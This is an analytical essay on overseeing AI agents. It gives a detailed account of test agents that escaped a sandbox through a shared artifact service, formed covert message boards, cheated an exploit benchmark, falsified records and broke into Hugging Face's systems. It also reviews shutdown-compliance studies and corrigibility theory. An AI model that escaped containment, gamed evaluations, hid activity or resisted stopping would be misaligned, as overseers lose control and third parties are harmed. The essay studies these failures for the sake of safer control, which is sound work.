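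*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives this kind of limit and compares it with measurements from earlier research. In those measurements, agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and agents with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. Statistically independent errors can't multiply the risk by more than the number of agents, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents, unless the errors were correlated or the researchers measured amplification differently.

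It is less clear how much this affects results. In a statistical analysis in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the coefficient for error amplification is 0.014, with a confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.074, so there is no good evidence that amplification had an effect of its own, at least as measured from the agents' written records. The added work of coordination is clearer. The number of turns grew with the number of agents to the power of 1.724, so doubling the agents more than tripled the turns a supervisor would have to read.

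Errors can also pass from one agent to another. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. Hearing the same claim from several other agents made an agent more likely to accept it, even though they might all have got it from the same source.

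Better models may not solve this problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost total agreement and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. It suggests that capable models give more persuasive reasons, so other models are more likely to defer to them.

MAKER avoids this because its voters never see one another's answers. Agreement among ten cloud agents is some evidence that they have read a label correctly if each examined it separately, but it adds very little evidence if nine of them have read the first one's notes.

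### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete. Chen and colleagues treat the growth in these horizons as a measured trend rather than a law, because it is disputed whether tasks are comparable across model generations and whether the results apply to messier real work.

Anthropic's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is a time horizon at a 50% success rate, which few companies would accept for work on their live systems. The 80% horizon is about a quarter as long in METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about a fifth as long on a typical log-logistic curve. If either ratio held, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take a person three or four hours.

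A time horizon also doesn't measure how an agent fails. Honestly reporting failure and ruining the project both count as failures, though only the second is an emergency for a supervisor. A grader that rewards only completion has the same limitation.

Cheating makes the figure even harder to interpret. Suppose an agent attempts a set of 16-hour tasks, completes 40% of them honestly, fails 40%, and passes the other 20% by cheating, for example by tampering with the test. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, its success rate is 40%, and its 50% horizon on the same log-logistic curve is about 10 hours. If they leave out the cheating runs, the horizon is 16 hours. If they count them as successes, it is about 26 hours. Horizons are therefore hard to compare unless evaluators also report how often the agent cheated and how they scored those runs.

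## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. All three failures contributed. The agents took on aims that OpenAI had ruled out, hundreds of them worked together faster than anyone could follow, and much of what they did was based on a mistaken belief about how the test worked.

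Two long accounts of the intrusion appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The test and the models

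The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can hack. Each task names a piece of software and a vulnerability in it. The agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, which proves it got in.

To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking. It relied instead on isolating each agent in its own sandbox, an environment with no direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all fetch it from a shared internal service called Artifactory.

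About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Two months of warnings

The first signs came in May, during training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't access. It kept looking for a solution and tried, unsuccessfully, to get online through Artifactory. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

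| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory during an ExploitGym run | Received an alert and traced it to the run, but responders advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 4–6 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it went down | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw |
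| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | Resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Received an alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and began containment |

The responders on 27 June had established that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But when OpenAI rebuilt the service a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating.

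There may have been an even earlier warning. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that, as early as 13 May, OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they had found one. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

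### From a test to another company

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the evaluations resumed. It meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They arrived at it through a chain of sub-goals:

1. *Pass the test.* This was the goal OpenAI gave them, together with an instruction to use only the named vulnerability.
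2. *Get the flag another way.* Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved with that vulnerability. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task.
3. *Satisfy the scorer.* The agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. They concluded from it that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method.
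4. *Learn how the scorer works.* They couldn't fool it without knowing what it checked.
5. *Look for that information at Hugging Face.* The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, and broke further into the company's systems to search for them.

The third step was based on a mistake. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

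This was a silent error because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never saw its score. The agents also passed the belief on to new agents as fact. Most of the later work, including the attack, depended on that belief, much as the cloud agent's weekend of savings depended on one misread label.

If somebody had told the agents the truth, most would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would probably still have cheated by submitting the flags. So the false belief helps explain why they attacked another company, but not why they were trying to get around the test.

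The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to understand the scorer. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

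Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, since another agent's records could reveal both a solution and how the scorer treated it. Still, Wijk and colleagues' explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had a way to produce the flags.

The chain also partly fits both explanations for unwanted sub-goals. The agents usually started looking for a way around the test after finding their tasks impossible, which is consistent with trained persistence. Later, many acquired access before they had a specific use for it, which is consistent with the planning argument. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. One important coordinator gave up on the attack when it found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test, as a planner should when a sub-goal stops being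 useful.

### How discoveries passed from agent to agent

The main board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent this successor a file of findings and unfinished projects, so the successor didn't have to repeat that work. It went on to organise hundreds of other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the successor, sometimes through several other agents.

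The attack on Hugging Face grew in the same way. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. Another agent searched and, the next morning, found some that users had accidentally made public (OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two). The agent shared them on the board, and early on 11 July it used the site to extract confidential information from one of Hugging Face's servers. A second agent repeated this and posted instructions, and hundreds of others switched to the attack. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems and became one of the attack's main coordinators.

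No single agent needed to plan the whole intrusion or run long enough to complete it. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-lived agents of similar ability couldn't have achieved some of what the group did. One agent can continue where another stops, so the time horizon of a single agent is a poor guide to what many can do together.

Some agents also stopped putting their own tests first and volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help the others. One had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after other agents urged it to. This looks more like goal drift than ordinary reward hacking, because these agents weren't trying to raise their own scores. The success of the group seems to have replaced the task that OpenAI had set. However, many of these agents already believed they couldn't pass, so they may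 have thought they were giving up very little.

The agents' discoveries could outlast the board. OpenAI wiped the old messages when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July. But it had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and agents running on that model soon found a new way to leave messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

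### Knowing that it was out of scope

The agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, but then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues found no agent that believed hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. They based this on only 10 to 30 records, so it doesn't show that all 700 agents understood the limits, but it is stronger evidence of awareness than exists for AISI's incident. OpenAI had also told the agents which vulnerability to use and that any other approach would fail. We therefore don't have to guess what the principal would have said to conclude that the attack meets the definition of an unspecified sub-goal.

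A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third found access to an email account and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private data set. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent complied. The agent that objected had itself found the credentials and been the first to extract data from Hugging Face.

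None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Several posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

### Machine speed or human response?

Once the attack began, it moved quickly. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal information. Agents ran their first command on the company's systems at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By the end, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

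The volume was also too great for a person to follow. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly 580 an hour. A person going through one a minute, day and night, would have read about a tenth of them. Mediafax's *Un model aflat în testare de OpenAI a compromis infrastructura* reports that Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend.

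But 13 hours is far longer than the PocketOS deletion took. Someone who received a clear alarm on Saturday morning could have stopped the evaluation before the agents ran any commands at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the monitor it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI received its first alert on 19 July, eight days after the breach began and six days after it ended. The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, and the company connected it to the breach only the next day, when it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised. By then Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. About eight of the nine days between the start of the breach and containment had therefore passed before OpenAI noticed a problem.

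On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI noticed the activity within about a day and understood where it came from, but decided not to stop the run. Metz and Stone point out in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had known since late May that its models were getting onto the internet. OpenAI accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

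Wiedermann-Moeller goes further and argues that catching the behaviour in May could have prevented the larger attack. That depends on what OpenAI would have done. When OpenAI did respond, on 5 and 6 July, it closed the hole and removed the shared password. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just over three hours later. Merely stopping the run on 27 June might also have helped only briefly, because the model would have kept the same habits and some of the tasks would still have been impossible.

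OpenAI had repaired a flaw in its software, but it also needed to deal with agents that kept searching for flaws. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

The human response was therefore the main limitation up to 7 July. From then on, the main problem was the lack of monitoring that could have let people intervene in the hours available. Machine speed made both weaknesses more harmful, because a company that resumes testing before it understands an incident gives the agents time to find another way out.

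OpenAI did not knowingly end the attack either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The three it names are impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals.

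The evidence for the first is strong. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may still be possible, though. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the named vulnerability, which is more than the 22% that no model has solved. Both figures can be right if models solved some of those targets by an unintended route.

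Persistence also mattered, because agents that OpenAI allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses this combination under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit".

OpenAI also found signs that training had encouraged the behaviour. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no option for this. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time, which earned it a reward. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, this kind of forbidden probing became more common. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI thinks the models had generalised from training in which they were supposed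 to collaborate.

These findings make "rare and unexpected" seem too generous. The attack may have been exceptional in scale, but the conditions behind it were fairly ordinary. OpenAI trained the model to persist and collaborate, and it admits that making every task solvable is hard in large training runs. Agents also started unauthorised message boards more than once. In July, other agents had set one up about five hours before the main board.

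Some critics think the emphasis on the models understates OpenAI's responsibility. In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the AI followed its instructions. He is right about the safeguards, and OpenAI also chose to let the run continue in June. But the agents disobeyed an instruction to use only the named vulnerability.

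### Would normal safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. It offers three kinds of evidence:

- Its filters would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers.
- With the instructions and harness from Codex, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.
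- A second model that reviews risky actions before they take effect would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record that OpenAI tested.

The evidence from the filters is the least informative. They detect hacking, and ExploitGym consists of hacking, so they would have flagged agents whether or not they broke the rules, and would have prevented the incident by stopping the test itself.

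The hundredfold reduction is more impressive, but it comes from preliminary experiments. It would cut the 1,200 agents on the board to about 12. A group that small would probably achieve much less, though the number of agents matters less when they can all use what one of them discovers. The reviewing model's advantage is that it could have blocked an action before it did any harm. But OpenAI tested it on records of agents that hadn't been trying to get past it, and the agents in the intrusion were good at getting past obstacles.

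Even if the claim is correct, it applies more to OpenAI's customers than to its laboratory. A company testing what a model can do without safeguards has to run it without some of them, so it needs other protection during the test.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues provide the best check on OpenAI's account, but OpenAI set the limits of their work. It chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they received came from 7 July or later. They didn't examine the events in May, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had responded. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it. They had no access to the research model, so they couldn't rerun it as METR had earlier recommended.

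OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future and acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

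The investigators started with about 80 records. By their second visit they had roughly 285, which OpenAI estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them records of nearly all of it. With this fuller access, they discovered that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. The falsifications they saw were obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

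Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed a lie.

Others have criticised both reports for their omissions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. The blogger thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, calls OpenAI's account "highly incomplete" and the outside investigation "localized and incomplete". He also quotes a later statement in which OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties about activity by its models. OpenAI still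 describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case it has identified, but the number of other cases makes it harder to treat the attack as a one-off. Wijk and colleagues had also agreed not to investigate whether it was part of a wider pattern.

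## Instructions, questions and stopping

OpenAI's instruction to the agents that attacked Hugging Face ruled out what they did, so wording alone can't make an agent safe. Instructions are still the easiest control for a principal to use. A principal can use them to limit what the agent may do and to specify when it should give up or ask a question.

### Why a list of prohibitions is never complete

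If the company adds "never delete a backup" to its instruction about the cloud bill, the agent could instead shorten the period for which the provider keeps backups, and the provider would then delete them. If the company forbids that too, the agent could move the backups to a cheaper service that takes a week to restore them. The agent is still looking for savings, without necessarily trying to evade the rules, and each rule covers only the method that somebody thought of.

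*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares this problem to the incomplete contracts that economists study, because nobody can specify in advance a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) goes further and argues that if designers penalise deception but a highly capable agent still gains by misleading them, the agent has a reason to search for methods that their definition of deception doesn't cover. The paper compares such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster because it burns bread.

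### Three ways to rewrite the instruction

A scope of authority states what the agent may do and excludes everything else:

> Cut the bill by 20% before Monday. You may switch off computers in the test account and delete storage volumes there that have the tag "expired". Change nothing else.

A list of prohibitions works only if the company foresees every harmful action. A scope lists the actions the agent may take, so if the company forgets a useful one, it loses some savings instead of its data. But a scope doesn't protect a customer database that somebody has tagged "expired" by mistake.

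A good scope statement identifies the action, the object and the environment. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how clearly instructions specified each of these in 69 kinds of infrastructure task, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. Agents acted on the wrong object or did more than they should have in 55.8–67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. (The paper also gives this range as a share of only the runs in which the agent acted.) Nearly all the instructions were deliberately vague, so these aren't rates for ordinary work. Vagueness about the object caused most of the wrong-target errors. Agents were barely more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems, so a principal shouldn't expect the word "production" to make an agent careful.

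Agents mostly respect limits they know about. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) gave agents 48 tasks, each in seven versions: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Agents obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs with complete instructions, 46.6% with ambiguous constraints and 4.7% with missing ones. The last figure shows how rarely agents stayed within limits they had to guess, but it isn't evidence of disobedience, because nobody had told them the rules.

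The company can also add explicit conditions for giving up:

> If you can't save 20% within these limits, stop and report the largest saving you found. If the system refuses you permission, don't look for another way in. An honest report of 15% counts as finishing the job.

This addresses persistence because the agent no longer has to choose between success and failure. It also gives the agent a stopping point, which "cut the bill" does not.

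The third addition is a duty to ask:

> If you aren't sure what a volume holds, ask the engineer on call. Work on something else until she replies, and leave the volume alone if she doesn't.

Asking a question can settle cases the company didn't foresee, including some that a strict scope would wrongly exclude. However, this works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure.

### The off-switch game

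Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple game to show when an agent benefits from letting a person decide. A robot is considering an action. Its only aim is to do what is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the cloud agent is about to delete some old volumes. It estimates that the deletion is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the company. If it deletes them without asking, the result is worth 0 on average, the same as if it switches itself off. If it first asks an engineer who knows the right answer, she will allow a good deletion and prevent a bad one. Asking is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, or 5 on average. The agent does better by asking because the engineer's decision gives it information it lacks.

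This advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the engineer makes mistakes:

| Agent's confidence that the deletion is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an engineer who never errs | Value of asking an engineer who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

In this example, asking is better than acting only if the engineer's error rate is lower than the agent's chance of being wrong. An agent that is 90% confident should ask an engineer who errs 5% of the time, but not one who errs 20%. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

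But an overconfident agent will reason the same way. If it has misread a label but is 99% sure it read it correctly, it will conclude that a fallible engineer has little to add. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person isn't perfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

Uncertainty about its goal may not be enough to make an agent accept being stopped. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Its designers were mistaken about what it should learn, and its uncertainty doesn't cover that mistake. The off-switch game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only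 source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself.

### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asks about everything is useless, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an underconfident agent will be ineffective. But a duty to ask can be limited. If the person answers correctly, a question is worth asking when the burden of asking is smaller than the expected loss from acting without asking, which is the chance that the action is wrong multiplied by the damage it would do if it were.

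Suppose each question costs the company $10 of an engineer's time. An unlabelled volume has a 1% chance of holding data whose loss would cost $50,000. The expected loss from deleting it is $500, so the agent should ask. Restarting an idle test machine has a 5% chance of being a mistake, but one that would cost only $20. The expected loss is $1, so the agent should go ahead without asking. With $50,000 at stake, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds one in 5,000.

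Grouping questions makes them cheaper. Asking about 300 volumes separately would cost $3,000, while an engineer might review them all in an hour in a single table sorted by owner. Waiting for an answer is also cheap here, because deleting a volume on Monday instead of Saturday adds only two days of storage charges. Asking becomes less useful if the agent does it so often that people stop reading the questions properly.

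The weak point is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. The agent that misreads the customer database's label puts that chance near zero, so it doesn't ask. The company should therefore require the agent to ask before certain types of action, such as any permanent deletion, however sure the agent is.

### How often agents ask

Agents seem to ask mostly when they are stuck. Huang and colleagues estimated how much questions could have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The smaller gain implies that agents asked in roughly one in twenty of those runs. An agent has difficulty continuing without a goal, but it can finish a task without knowing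 the constraints, so nothing prompts it to ask about them.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three.

Agents may also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on underspecified office tasks with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By that point, the cloud agent could already have deleted the volumes.

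Better prompts may not be enough to fix this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that models learn mainly to answer questions and default to asking safe, generic ones unless they are rewarded for reducing uncertainty. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models relying on prompts alone either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

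Li and colleagues therefore train models with two rewards. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability a fixed reference model gives the correct answer, so a useful question earns more than a vague one. The second rewards or penalises the choice to ask or answer, depending on whether the query was ambiguous. Asking can now earn a reward, which changes the incentive that makes agents persist. But each training example needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label, which are much easier to provide for a short query than for a task that takes a weekend.

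### Admitting that a task is impossible

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made solvable tasks impossible by removing tools. They ran three models on each task, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. People checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible.

The researchers then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best but went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average. Qwen3.5-9B did worst, at 73.9%. In a set of customer service tasks with long exchanges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead with 99.1%. A few of these decisions to go ahead may have been correct, since some of the tasks were probably still solvable.

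These models were explicitly told to check and had a complete list of tools to check against. The cloud agent would have less information, because nothing it reads on Friday shows whether the 20% target is attainable. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of mistaken continuation from 54.6% to 17.5%. The company could similarly have one agent judge whether the target is realistic before another starts making cuts.

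An agent that continues with an impossible task may also misreport what happened. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that could have reported the problem or messaged the user. Some instead invented buttons that weren't on the screen, skipped steps they couldn't carry out, or announced success too early. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) finds that agents make up explanations, such as error codes, when their rules forbid every honest reply. So a rule for when to give up works only if the other rules let the agent say truthfully why it stopped.

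### What accepting a stop would require

Accepting a stop from someone else is a different property from deciding to give up, and theorists have defined it in two main ways.

Orseau and Armstrong ask in *Safely Interruptible Agents* how to prevent an agent from learning to avoid interruptions. They imagine a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot loses its reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

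A safely interruptible agent eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, values each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so an interruption doesn't lower the value of the action that led to it. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, even if it was forced, so interruptions do lower that value. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible under certain conditions.

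The proof for Q-learning assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the agent the correct reward. Language-model agents don't meet these conditions. If their training scores any run that somebody stops as 0, it discourages whatever led to the interruption, much as Sarsa does.

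Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It must tolerate being altered or turned off, refrain from deceiving or manipulating them, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve their ability to correct it in future. For the narrower problem of a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
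2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are in tension. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 10 and shutting down on command at 2. It then has a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If it values shutting down at 15, it has a reason to make them press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Making the two values equal removes both incentives in a simple case, but an agent that is indifferent between the two outcomes has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements.

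Nobody has shown that language-model agents are corrigible in this sense either. The requirements concern an agent's incentives, and a language model has no written list of values that an engineer could inspect. An experiment can show that an agent stopped on one occasion, but it can't rule out that the agent would have a reason to resist on another.

### Whether agents stop when told

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into the records of 150 coding tasks and sessions and tested how seven recent models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of tasks, 3.6% in another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any set, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7%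 in one.

Without the signature check, models complied with requests to stop much less often. On command-line tasks, Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0 to 23%, and Qwen's to 47.5%. Some of this caution is reasonable, because an attacker could easily sabotage an agent that obeys every request to stop. When Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. Supervisors therefore need a way to prove who they are.

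In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after a model had confirmed the signature. Some models prioritized finishing their work. In response to a shutdown request about its budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". With the signature check available, models resisted least when told that the team had cancelled the task. This fits the Google DeepMind team's finding that models accepted shutdown once their task was done.

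These tests measure only what a model does after someone asks it to stop. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score.

A model can also notice an order to stop and ignore it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) told two older OpenAI models to halt during a routine server check. The models never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but carried on every time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs in the same set-up. The samples are small, but Munirathinam proposes a rule that is a useful addition to any instruction. An agent told to halt should not treat an unfinished task as a reason to continue. It should do only what is needed to leave things in a safe state, then report what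 it has done.

Munirathinam also had the harness end the loop when it detected the halt signal. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the agents decided whether to stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains the difference: the model weighs an instruction in the prompt against other considerations, whereas the harness is ordinary software that someone can stop by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever text the model produces next.

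## Limits on action, reversibility and checkpoints

Ending the loop in the harness stopped every run in Munirathinam's experiment, but somebody still has to send the stop signal in time. A company can depend less on that signal if it limits beforehand what the agent can do and sets up its systems so people can undo the agent's mistakes.

### Six kinds of limit

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels, which for the cloud agent might look like this:

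- Tools: the agent sees no command for creating accounts.
- Steps: it can't delete anything while it is still taking an inventory.
- Objects: its delete command works only in the test account.
- Data: it receives the names and prices of volumes, but no customer records.
- Delegation: an agent that it starts to handle databases can't touch anything else.

Narrow access limits the harm from unspecified sub-goals however fast the agent acts, because an agent whose token works only for the test account can't delete backups anywhere else. Like a written scope, it doesn't prevent mistakes inside the permitted area.

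Companies rarely achieve least privilege in practice, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). General-purpose agents do varied work, so estimates of the access a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. Companies may be tempted to grant broad access and trust the agent to use as little of it as possible.

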